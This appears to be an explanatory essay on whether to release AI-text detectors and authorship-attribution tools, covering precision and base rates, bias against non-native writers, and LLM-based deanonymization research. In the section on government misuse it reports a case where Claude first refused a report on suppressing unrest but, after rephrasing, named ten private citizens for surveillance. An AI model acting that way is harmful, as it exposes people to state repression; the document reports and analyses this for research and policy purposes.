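# Deciding whether to release a classifier that can catch fake text or identify dissidents

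## What the release decision is about

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Examples include spam filters, AI-text detectors (which estimate whether a machine wrote a text) and authorship attribution software (which works out who wrote a text by comparing it with texts by known authors). Whoever builds a classifier has to decide whether to release it, and to whom. The decision is hard when the same ability makes the program both useful and dangerous, as is often the case with programs that recognise patterns in writing.

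In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), Hovy and Spruit give examples of language technology that can both help and harm. Stylometry, which analyzes authorship through measurable habits of style such as how often common words occur, can help trace the origin of a historic text, but it can also endanger the anonymity of political dissenters. Censors can use software that decodes slang and hidden messages, and the techniques that detect fake reviews can also write them. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on large language models, credits Hovy and Spruit with being the first in their field to raise the issue. When they searched the field's main archive of papers for "ethic*", they found three results. They raised the issue then because language researchers, who had mostly studied newspaper text and old novels, had just begun to work with social media posts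 by living authors.

*HALvest-Contrastive* (2024) presents a collection of academic papers for training authorship attribution tools. It lists plagiarism checks and the detection of machine-written text among the benefits of stylometry, and the unmasking of whistleblowers and politically vulnerable authors among its dangers. The collection contains only signed papers, so it doesn't expose anyone by itself, but a model trained on it may also identify who wrote other texts.

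Hovy and Spruit made two further points that bear on release. The first is that a model implicitly treats all language as if it came from its training sample, so it does worse, or fails outright, on people whom the sample left out. A decade later, the effect is easy to reproduce. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), Ozaman ran five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT. The worst flagged 81.4% of them as machine-written, and another flagged 79.6% of the student essays and reports. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a sample of the passages and found that many were broken or read like machine translation, which makes the figures somewhat less reliable. But the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 passages that passed the check.

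The other point is that programs should not always have to answer. If a program guesses a customer's gender wrong in an email greeting, the customer is puzzled or amused. Given suitable training data, the same method will guess religion or sexual orientation, where a mistake is more serious. Hovy and Spruit therefore want developers to ask, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If so, the program should be able to abstain, that is, return no answer when the evidence is too weak. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, takes a similar approach. Its AI detector gives no report on languages it does not support, including Kazakh, so machine-written Kazakh passes unchecked.

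An authorship attribution program that is forced to give an answer can direct suspicion at innocent people in the true author's demographic group. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* reports no bias across demographic groups as long as the true author was among the candidates. When the researchers removed the true author, the program tended to pick people who shared a demographic characteristic with that author. An investigator with a list of suspects that omits the true author would still get a name, and it would tend to be that of someone from the author's own group.

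### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score, and whoever deploys them picks the threshold above which the classifier flags a case. The deployer can therefore change which cases are flagged without changing the classifier. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.51 and 0.99. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with the threshold at 0.95, only the second does.

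A small invented example can define the quantities needed for a release decision. Of 1,000 texts, machines wrote 100 and people wrote 900. A detector flags 80 of the machine-written texts and 9 of the human-written ones.

| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 891 | 911 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 cases, 100 of which are targets, the kind it is meant to find. It flags 80 of the targets and 9 of the other 900 cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that are targets, here 10%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of targets that the classifier flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are targets, here 80 of 89, or about 90%.

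People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. "A false positive rate of 1%" sounds like a 1% chance that a flagged writer is innocent. In this case about 10% of the flagged texts are the work of honest writers, because the 1% applies to a much larger group. Schnell, in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), describes the confusion as one of direction. The true positive rate is the probability of a flag given that a machine wrote the text, while a teacher with a flagged essay wants the probability that a machine wrote the text given the flag. To get from one to the other takes the base rate, *b*:

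precision = (*b* × true positive rate) / (*b* × true positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), or about 0.90. The base rate depends on the texts being checked, so improving the detector won't change it. In Schnell's example, the same detector's precision rises from about 16% to 95% as the share of machine-written essays rises from 1% to half.

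Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is the figure the public most often sees, but it is a poor guide when the thing being detected is rare. The detector in the table is right 97.1% of the time. A program that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time on the same texts and catch no machine-written text. If machines had written only 1% of the texts, it would score 99%, as Google points out in its definitions of these measures. A low false positive rate can mislead in the same way. One of the five detectors that Ozaman tried on Kazakh flagged almost no human-written passages at its standard threshold, but it also flagged almost no machine-written ones.

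The percentage a detector displays may be none of these quantities. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" could be an estimated probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, a rank within a reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. The meaning of a score also varies with the kind of text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold at which each of four detectors best separated human from machine text. For Pangram, a commercial detector, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels.

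Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but also makes it miss more machine-written text. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the detector in the table flags only 2 human texts, and the number of machine-written texts it catches falls from 80 to 60. Precision rises to about 97%, but the detector now misses 40 machine-written texts instead of 20. Jabarian and Imas suggest first fixing the highest false positive rate the institution will tolerate, then setting each detector's threshold to stay within it and comparing how much machine text each one still catches. Under a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors that still caught machine text well. Their test used 1,992 human passages from six everyday genres, each with a machine-written counterpart. They do not expect the ranking to last, since writers, language models and detectors all keep changing.

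The operator makes a similar choice when deciding which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as a flag and accepted lower confidence, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. They could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which of the newer applicants used AI.

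Better engineering improves this trade-off, but only up to a limit. Schnell imagines a perfect detector that knows exactly how likely every possible text is to come from a person and from a machine, with the two sources equally common. Even this detector has an average error of ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. TV is 0 when people and machines write identically, which makes detection no better than chance, and 1 when no text could come from both. Ordinary prose surely lies in between, since a person and a machine can both write the same plain paragraph. Experiments are needed to measure how much the two overlap, and the overlap may be smaller for longer texts.

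### Deliberate misuse and unintended harm

The arithmetic so far has dealt with the classifier's mistakes, but the dissident in Hovy and Spruit's example is harmed when the classifier works. If "machine-written" in the table is replaced with "written by the dissident" and a security service runs the program, the 80 correct flags do the most harm. The 9 innocent texts that are also flagged put whoever wrote them at risk. A more accurate program would flag fewer innocent texts but expose more of the dissident's writing.

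*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in terms of that second kind of harm, as the malicious reuse of research products, such as software or data, whose makers meant no harm. Malicious reuse means an application that harms people, particularly marginalised groups. The definition excludes unintended harm, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes tools whose main purpose is already harmful, and the paper counts the prediction of reoffending among these. Fifty-six per cent of the researchers surveyed for the paper agreed with an earlier, looser wording, but most respondents found it too vague.

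Hovy and Spruit had used the term "dual use" far more broadly, for unintended consequences that damage people's lives. Kaffee and colleagues object that this wording leaves out malicious reuse. That seems a little harsh, since Hovy and Spruit's examples include censorship and the exposure of dissenters, both deliberate acts by someone other than the researcher. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) presents both definitions and keeps the broad one.

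Read strictly, the narrow definition could exclude a state that unmasks a critic and then prosecutes them under its own censorship law. Kaffee and colleagues focus on violence and separate it from sanction, which they describe as violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalty for breaking a rule. They almost certainly did not intend this exclusion, because their checklist for researchers has separate questions about government surveillance and about oppression.

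A developer deciding whether to release a classifier has to count three kinds of harm, and counting them all matters more than which definition of dual use the developer chooses. The first is a false flag, as when a school uses the detector for its advertised purpose and it wrongly flags a student who wrote an essay unaided. A developer who looked only for dual use in the narrow sense of malicious reuse would miss this harm. The second is a correct flag that someone misreads. Jabarian and Imas point out that a language model may have written a whole text, rephrased a draft by someone working in a second language, or only corrected the grammar. A flag can be right about the model's involvement and still lead a teacher to the wrong conclusion about cheating. Neither error rates nor the narrow definition of dual use would cover this case. The third is a correct flag that serves an unjust end,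 such as identifying a dissident, which a developer who looked only at error rates would miss. Higher accuracy reduces false flags, but it doesn't prevent misreading and can make the unjust use worse.

One of van Miltenburg's 23 respondents called the dual-use question ridiculous because matches, hammers and kitchen sinks have harmful uses too. This is a fair objection to the label, since almost anything qualifies as dual-use, and calling a classifier dual-use doesn't settle whether to release it. The objection is weaker against a decision that compares how much harm and benefit a release would bring, because a classifier could help a ministry search a million posts for one author in a way that a hammer could not.

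The limited evidence suggests that researchers worry about misuse more than they act on it. Kaffee and colleagues ran their survey online from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished. Among those 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research and 46% thought about it often or always, yet 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is small and almost entirely European and North American. People who care about the subject were also probably more likely to finish, so the field as a whole may do even less. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in published work. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), they read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language software and defences against them, and found no discussion of ethics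 in 41. None discussed dual use under that name, though 37% mentioned misuse.

Lent and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the checklist from *Thorny Roses*. Its yes-or-no questions cover whether anyone could use the work for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people. The answer is nearly always yes in security research, and it is yes for stylometry too, so a developer who has answered the questions still does not know whether to release the classifier.

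The developer first needs to list the good and bad uses of the same capability, then measure the classifier's errors on the people it will actually judge, who may be very different from the people in the test data. The next step is to estimate how much a flag would harm the person who receives it, whether or not the flag is right. The developer can then weigh benefit against harm, and only after that choose who gets access and in what form, from open publication to no release at all.

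## Listing the uses, from detecting machine text to identifying authors

A magazine might want to detect machine text when screening submissions, and a police force might want to identify who wrote a threatening letter. *Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2023) treats these two tasks as one problem. Authorship attribution assigns a text to its true author out of *k* candidates, and detecting machine text is the case where *k* is 2 and the candidates are "human" and "machine". Researchers have also built detectors from features that stylometry had long used to tell people apart, such as short word sequences, parts of speech and readability scores.

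Although the two uses share a definition, a detector trained to choose between "human" and "machine" can't unmask a blogger, because it has no label for a particular person. To identify the blogger, somebody would have to collect samples of the blogger's writing and train a new classifier, which they could do just as well without the detector. For several years this gave developers a decent reason to think about the two uses separately.

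General-purpose language models have weakened that reason. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single text and asked, in nearly the same words each time, whether a person or a machine wrote it, which company's model wrote it, or which person did. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from the three largest American developers. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also named the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

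The model identifies authors more reliably when it has already seen more of their writing. Opus 5.5 named the author for 92% of the stories by writers it had labeled as very familiar, and for none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. An exiled journalist with many signed articles is therefore much easier to identify than someone posting for the first time. Matching a text to a username does not directly reveal the writer's legal name, but it may help someone find it.

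### Attribution and disguise in one programme

Since late 2022 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has run a programme called HIATUS. It pays for software that identifies authors by their style and for software that rewrites a text so that its style no longer reveals the author. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the first is meant to help agencies find out who is behind malicious information campaigns and illegal activity, and the second to protect writers who would be in danger if hostile readers identified them. Both kinds of software must explain their results to non-experts.

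IARPA's *Intelligence Summary* calls attribution and privacy aspects of the same challenge, which is to find the habits that stay with a writer across different kinds of text, whether to match them or remove them. Outside evaluators test each team's systems against rival teams' systems on a hidden collection of documents in several languages. An attribution system does well if it finds texts by the same author in a large collection, and a privacy system does well if it prevents this. The programme's manager expected the competition to speed up progress on both sides, so money spent on protecting authors also helps improve ways of identifying them.

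The work was planned to last 45 months, until around the middle of 2026. GSA's *Experiments*, a page from the US General Services Administration, adds detecting AI-generated text to the programme's aims, and human trafficking and online fraud to the crimes it should help fight. IARPA offers the software free to US government agencies and their contractors, and has already given some of it to several agencies. The offer includes the privacy tools meant for writers in danger, so government agencies get those first too. Outside researchers can request a development dataset.

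### Counting common words

Stylometry can be done on a small budget. In November 2022 a programmer, costco, opened stylometry.net, where visitors could enter a username from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and see the 20 users whose writing was most similar. Building it took a little Python code and $8 to rent a server for a day (costco, 2022, *Show HN*).

The program looked at very common sequences in English: one, two or three words long, and one, two or three characters long. It took the 200 most common of each kind and recorded how often each user wrote them, which gives about 1,200 numbers per user. It then compared users by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, this is

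similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

Suppose the program counted only "the", "and" and "of". If one user wrote them 6, 3 and 2 times and another wrote them 12, 6 and 4 times, their similarity would be 1, because they used the words in the same proportions. A third user with counts of 3, 6 and 2 would have a similarity of 40/49, or about 0.82, to the first.

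Hacker News users tried the site on themselves. One recognised all of their roughly ten old accounts. Another had four accounts, and whichever one they entered, the other three came up near the top. But many people who said they had never had a second account also got long lists of close matches. The site put a name in bold when each user appeared in the other's top 20, which costco considered a good sign. One user with no other accounts got 19 bold names, all with scores above 0.6, and another guessed that about 30% of bold names were real matches. These reports are anecdotal, and people with secret accounts have good reason to deny having them.

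No score threshold would have separated the real matches from the rest. One user's own old accounts scored around 0.3, while strangers often scored above 0.6. costco thought a score above 0.9 almost guaranteed a match, but had seen definite matches at 0.6. The site also always returned 20 names, whether or not the user had another account, so a correct list could contain no secret accounts. costco had to explain several times that the site only listed similar writers and that visitors had to investigate further themselves.

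Some false matches seemed to come from a shared native language. Two Russian speakers noticed that their closest matches looked Russian or Slavic, judging partly by the usernames. Another user thought they had matched with someone from Argentina because Spanish influenced both people's English. Nobody tested this explanation, but it fits the demographic pattern that *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* found in wrong guesses.

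A user with some knowledge of forensic linguistics objected that counting words mixes up how people write with what they write about, and that a good matcher should still work when the writer changes the subject. costco replied to similar comments that common words have little to do with topic. That is partly true, but one user's top match was someone they had recently argued with, because each had quoted the other at length. Another user attributed several matches to the job advertisements that they and the matched users had all posted.

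### When the texts come from different places

Identifying an author gets harder when the known and unknown texts come from different platforms. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, give the example of an employee who leaks evidence of wrongdoing and whose employer compares the leak with her emails. They collected text from people who had publicly linked their accounts on different sites. Standard methods identified the author 83.5% of the time when all the text came from one platform, but only 34.3% of the time when they had to learn from one platform and identify authors on another.

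People write differently on different sites, and Twitter's 140-character limit at the time made them drop words and abbreviate. Overdorf and Greenstadt raised accuracy to as much as 70%, partly by adding other people's texts from the target platform so that the program could learn how tweeting changes people's style. Even lower accuracy would worry a whistleblower, since the experiments involved no more than about 50 authors and an employer may have an even shorter list of suspects. The method would be much less useful for searching the whole internet.

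Newer methods narrow the gap. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) comes from the University of Southern California, one of the HIATUS contractors, and uses the HIATUS test collections. In one test, the system gets instructions for making a curtain tie-back and has to find a news report about an earthquake by the same author. The other candidates include someone else's instructions for making a rug, which a system that relied on topic would choose. To teach the system to ignore topic, the researchers trained it on two texts by each of 197,559 authors, choosing pairs on very different subjects.

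The system uses a fast model to make a shortlist, then a slower model reads the unknown text together with each shortlisted candidate. On the two test collections, its top eight results included a text by the right author 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points more often than the best earlier system's did. The true author was always in the pool of tens of thousands of candidates. An investigator with other evidence could make good use of eight results, but most of them may point to the wrong people.

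A tool like this needs a collection of writing to search. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent, a language model that can use tools, and asked it to identify who wrote news articles. When the agent had to look for candidates on the web, its 20 suggestions included the true author in only 1.2% of cases. With a prepared database of authors and their articles, the figure was 78.1%. The agent ran on a 2025 model, and newer ones may search better. Still, a government that keeps files on its journalists would get far more out of the same program than a private stalker. Zhang and Zhang also had the agent advise authors on how to rewrite an article to hide their style.

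### Matching people by what they reveal

Changing one's style doesn't help much to stay anonymous if the text mentions a job, a city and an unusual hobby. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used such details to deanonymize accounts, linking anonymous or pseudonymous ones to real people or to other accounts. Stylometry researchers try to remove the influence of subject matter, whereas Lermen and colleagues made it their main source of evidence.

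They describe their method in four stages:

1. *Extract.* A language model turns a person's posts into a summary of details that might identify them, such as occupation, interests and facts mentioned in passing.
2. *Search.* The program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists, and finds the candidates closest to the target.
3. *Reason.* A language model compares the leading candidates with the target and picks one or none. In some of the tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
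4. *Calibrate.* The program ranks its matches by how confident it is in them, and abstains when confidence falls below a threshold.

One test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the matching accounts. Without the reasoning stage it found 4.4%, and an older method that compared fixed attributes such as employer and city found 0.1%. The test searched for the hidden accounts of known people, as an official with a list of suspected critics would want to do.

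Lermen and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, with an agent that could search the web. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and abstained on 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a skilled human investigator would have noticed the same clues but might have needed hours. Until now the time required has protected most people, because investigators rarely have reason to spend a day identifying one person.

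The people in these tests were easier to identify than most people who hide their names. The researchers needed to know who the users were to check the answers, so they chose people whose Hacker News pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Unlike a dissident, someone who openly shares their identity has probably never been careful about mentioning their employer. Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how many people the method can find. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real cases, but they didn't test this on accounts whose owners were trying to hide.

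The researchers came closest with a set of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not be certain.

Another assumption in most of the tests was that the person was somewhere among the candidates. In real searches, many targets won't be. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when only a share π of the targets have a match to find:

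precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of targets with a match for whom the program finds the right person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of those targets for whom it names the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of targets without a match for whom it names anyone. If the TPR were 50% and both error rates were 1%, precision, the share of names that are correct, would be 98% when every target has a match and 33% when only one in a hundred does.

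A program can guard against this by abstaining more often. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their method would still find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that precision requires the program to name somebody for no more than about one in a million of the targets who have no match. It made no errors on the 5,000 such targets in the experiment, but that is too few to establish a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

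### What the makers released

costco wanted stylometry.net to show how easily anyone could erode privacy online. Some users called the site evil or dangerous, and others said they would rather know what people could find out about them. One tried the account of someone with a notorious past and recognised the same person behind several newer accounts. They found the result creepy and kept the names to themselves. When another user objected to the example accounts on the site, costco removed them. costco was also reluctant to publish the code, fearing that a score of 0.8 or 0.9, together with something like the use of the anonymity network Tor, might be enough for a search warrant. Keeping the code private helped people on other forums more than those on Hacker News, because the site would look up any Hacker News user for anybody who asked. It later went offline.

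In *Linking Alt Accounts*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) disclosed much less. Kaufman tried a similar tool on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two connected forums, and announced that it could link people's accounts. Kaufman published neither the code nor the scores, and looked at the results only long enough to be fairly sure that the tool worked. It consistently matched the two halves of each user's writing, and it found at least one secret account that Kaufman already knew about. The post warned people without exposing anyone, but they could not judge from it how big the danger was.

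Tests on split accounts probably make the danger look bigger than it is. In *Doppelgänger Finder*, Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2014) found that methods tested this way did worse on accounts that people had really kept separate, where they often wrote about different subjects. Kaufman also wrote that the Hacker News tool had identified an account belonging to the site's founder, but users in the original discussion had disagreed about whose it was. Some pointed to its favourite subjects and turns of phrase, while others noticed that its score was lower than those of their own false matches.

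Lermen and colleagues published their general method and results but withheld the web-searching agent, its exact prompts, the matching code and the processed profiles. They argued that people and platforms need to know about the risk, and that ready-made code would make it trivial to attack real anonymous accounts. They also said that any moderately sophisticated person could already do the same with public models. If that is right, withholding the code mainly deters people who wouldn't bother to rebuild it. That could still be worth doing, since jealous former partners are a more common threat than security services.

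By November 2026, researchers had less to withhold. Desai and colleagues published parts of the prompt that asks a model to name a text's author. It is little more than a request for a name and an explanation, and anyone could write one like it. The companies that release the models have more control over this use than the researchers who study it. Desai and colleagues found that the models rarely refuse such requests, and that rewriting a text with AI, which Kaufman had recommended as a defence, only partly works.

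### Criminal forums and government critics

Identifying authors also has good uses, some of them well established. Afroz and colleagues looked for people with several accounts on four forums where members traded things such as stolen card numbers and hacked passwords. Among users whose accounts they could check, 85% of the pairs of accounts their program matched did belong to the same person, and it found 82% of all such pairs. On a German forum called Carders, it found at least ten previously unnoticed pairs. One member had been creating extra accounts to sell. Knowing which accounts belong together helps investigators work out how many people run a criminal business and how much they earn.

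Afroz and colleagues published their code. Administrators of the forums they studied also had reason to look for duplicate accounts, because members used them to cheat one another. On the largest forum, which was mostly Russian, having several accounts was among the top reasons for bans. So the program could also help administrators keep order in a criminal market, although that harm seems small compared with what investigators gain.

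Ordinary websites have a similar problem with banned users who return under new names. Moderation was one of the few uses costco could think of for stylometry.net, and some Hacker News users suggested using it to find Russian trolls. The technical task is the same whether a moderator links a new account to a banned troll or a government links an anonymous critic to an old account under a real name.

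Governments already use language models against their critics. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases from Anthropic's own service. A unit linked to Iran's security agencies used Anthropic's model Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Chinese operators had Claude score news and social media posts by political sensitivity for government briefings. In another Chinese case, Claude at first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which included stopping people from filing complaints, summoning them for questioning, and monitoring their movements and messages. An operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to connect identities across platforms and profile potential recruits.

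Most of this is large-scale reading and sorting, and none of these cases clearly involves identifying an anonymous writer by style. Anthropic found that another Iranian unit had built one tool to identify users of a messaging service and another to match phone numbers to names, but neither depends on how people write. There is good evidence that states use text analysis to find and track critics, but much less that they use stylometry. They may not need it when phone records or a malicious browser extension can identify the writer.

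Nearly all the detail about these cases comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, published a commentary on them in October, but every case they discussed came from Anthropic's report, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose the most notable examples. One case has some outside support, because a commercial system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, group and political leaning closely matched a leaked sales brochure that journalists had described in 2023.

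Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but some of the work continued. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards and produces a file on any phone number. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. Anthropic's threat intelligence chief told Axios that the company has also seen other operators move to open models after it blocked them (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

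Withholding a tool may make more difference in languages that existing models handle badly. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) that China's government gives researchers money and incentives to build language models for Uyghur and Tibetan. The government's stated purpose is to monitor and control what people say online in those languages, inside China and abroad. English has had good attribution software for years, so one more program would change little for an English-speaking dissident. A university group that published the first good attribution program for Uyghur could give the Chinese government something it is still paying to develop.

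## Measuring errors on the people who will be judged

After listing a classifier's uses, a developer needs to know how often it flags the wrong people, which a single overall error rate can hide. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 human-written essays, 9,500 by native English speakers and 500 by learners. It flags 19 of the native speakers' essays and 100 of the learners'. Its false positive rate is about 1.2% overall, but 0.2% for native speakers and 20% for learners. A language school that bought the detector because of its low overall rate would wrongly flag about one in five students who wrote their own essays.

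Gaps like this arise because, as Hovy and Spruit warned, a program does worse on language unlike its training sample. In *MD-ProTector*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained their own detector on ten kinds of English text, including restaurant reviews, news and scientific writing. On new texts of the same ten kinds, it recognised 95.8% of the human ones as human. They then trained ten more versions, each time leaving out one kind of text and testing on that kind. On average, these versions recognised only 61.5% of the human texts and wrongly flagged the rest as fake. The worst results were 13.9% on ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 25.7% on XSum, a collection of news articles. Each test used more than 3,200 human texts, so chance can't explain the results. None of the four rival methods recognised more than 20% of the stories or 36% of the news articles.

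The detector made far fewer errors on human texts when only the language models were unfamiliar. When the researchers left one family of models out of training at a time, it still recognised 95.6% of human texts as human. A developer who tests only against new models could therefore miss the problem.

The detector failed on the stories partly because of its threshold. Given one human and one machine story at random, it scored the machine's as more machine-like 86% of the time, so a threshold chosen on similar stories would have kept many of the human writers from being wrongly flagged. For the news articles, it did so 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a better threshold would have helped less. Han and colleagues advise testing a detector on human text from the intended subject or language before using it.

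### Why predictable writing gets flagged

Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine. They run the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and then compute the text's perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on through all *n* words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1 in 50 it is 50. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below some limit.

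People with a small English vocabulary tend to choose likely words, as do people writing formal reports, so a detector that looks only at predictability can mistake their writing for a machine's. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains this mistake by defining the evidence that a machine wrote a text as the probability that a machine would write it divided by the probability that a person would. A stock phrase from a cover letter is likely from either, so the ratio is near 1 and the phrase is little evidence of who wrote it. The detector roughly estimates the numerator and ignores the denominator.

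Some newer methods correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with the level expected for such a text. Smirnov checked how often several methods rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal human one, which an unbiased method would do half the time. A method that used only how highly the model ranked each word did so 91% of the time. Two methods that make the correction, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did so 45% and 33% of the time.

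Other detectors are trained on examples labeled "human" and "machine", without being programmed to use predictability. Smirnov found that they largely rely on it anyway, because it is the learned signal that still works on new language models. One such detector, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on a reference collection, flagged 40% of formal essays by native-speaking students. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of the text from models absent from its training data, it flagged 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections.

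Smirnov tried six families of technical fixes, and none protected formal writers without either weakening detection of new models or shifting errors to other people. Training on labeled examples of formal human writing did help, but it requires collecting such examples for every group that needs protection. Smirnov considers the unfairness inherent in this way of detecting text. That may be too pessimistic, since some commercial detectors have very low error rates on several kinds of human text.

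Watermark detectors avoid the problem. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that they test for a pattern that a human writer would produce only by chance, whatever the writer's style. But they can detect text only from models that add the watermark.

### Non-native writers since 2023

In the best-known study showing bias, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors in 2023 on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), the detectors flagged an average of 61.22% of these essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors were "near-perfect" on essays by American eighth-graders.

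Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that the essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the others. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them as machine-written, even though a machine had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

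With 91 essays, the figure for any one detector could easily be off by ten percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the gap. A more serious concern is that the writers differed in more than their first language, since one group was taking an English exam and the other was in middle school. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found evidence that the task alone can change a score. Four language models wrote Russian texts on 45 subjects, sometimes with a neutral brief and sometimes with instructions to avoid typical features of machine writing. Those instructions lowered the scores from three of the four detection methods and raised the scores from the fourth.

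Later studies have often found the same gap that Liang and colleagues did. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research relevant to medical students, found a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. Kirichenko also summarises a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which learners' essays were flagged more often across sixteen systems.

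A median hides how much detectors differ. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, had access to 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version corrected by a professional editor. They ran 13 public detectors at their standard settings. On the original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no ChatGPT text, the false positive rates were:

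| Detector | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% |
| BiScope | 0.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| RADAR | 88.3% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 93.1% |
| Four simple predictability measures | 99.8% to 100% |

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers to compare, so these figures can't show who fares worse. A detector with a high false positive rate may flag everyone too often without being biased against any group. Comparing the original manuscripts with their edited versions is more informative, since the author and content stay the same. Editing cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so whether paying for editing protects an author from being wrongly flagged depends on the detector.

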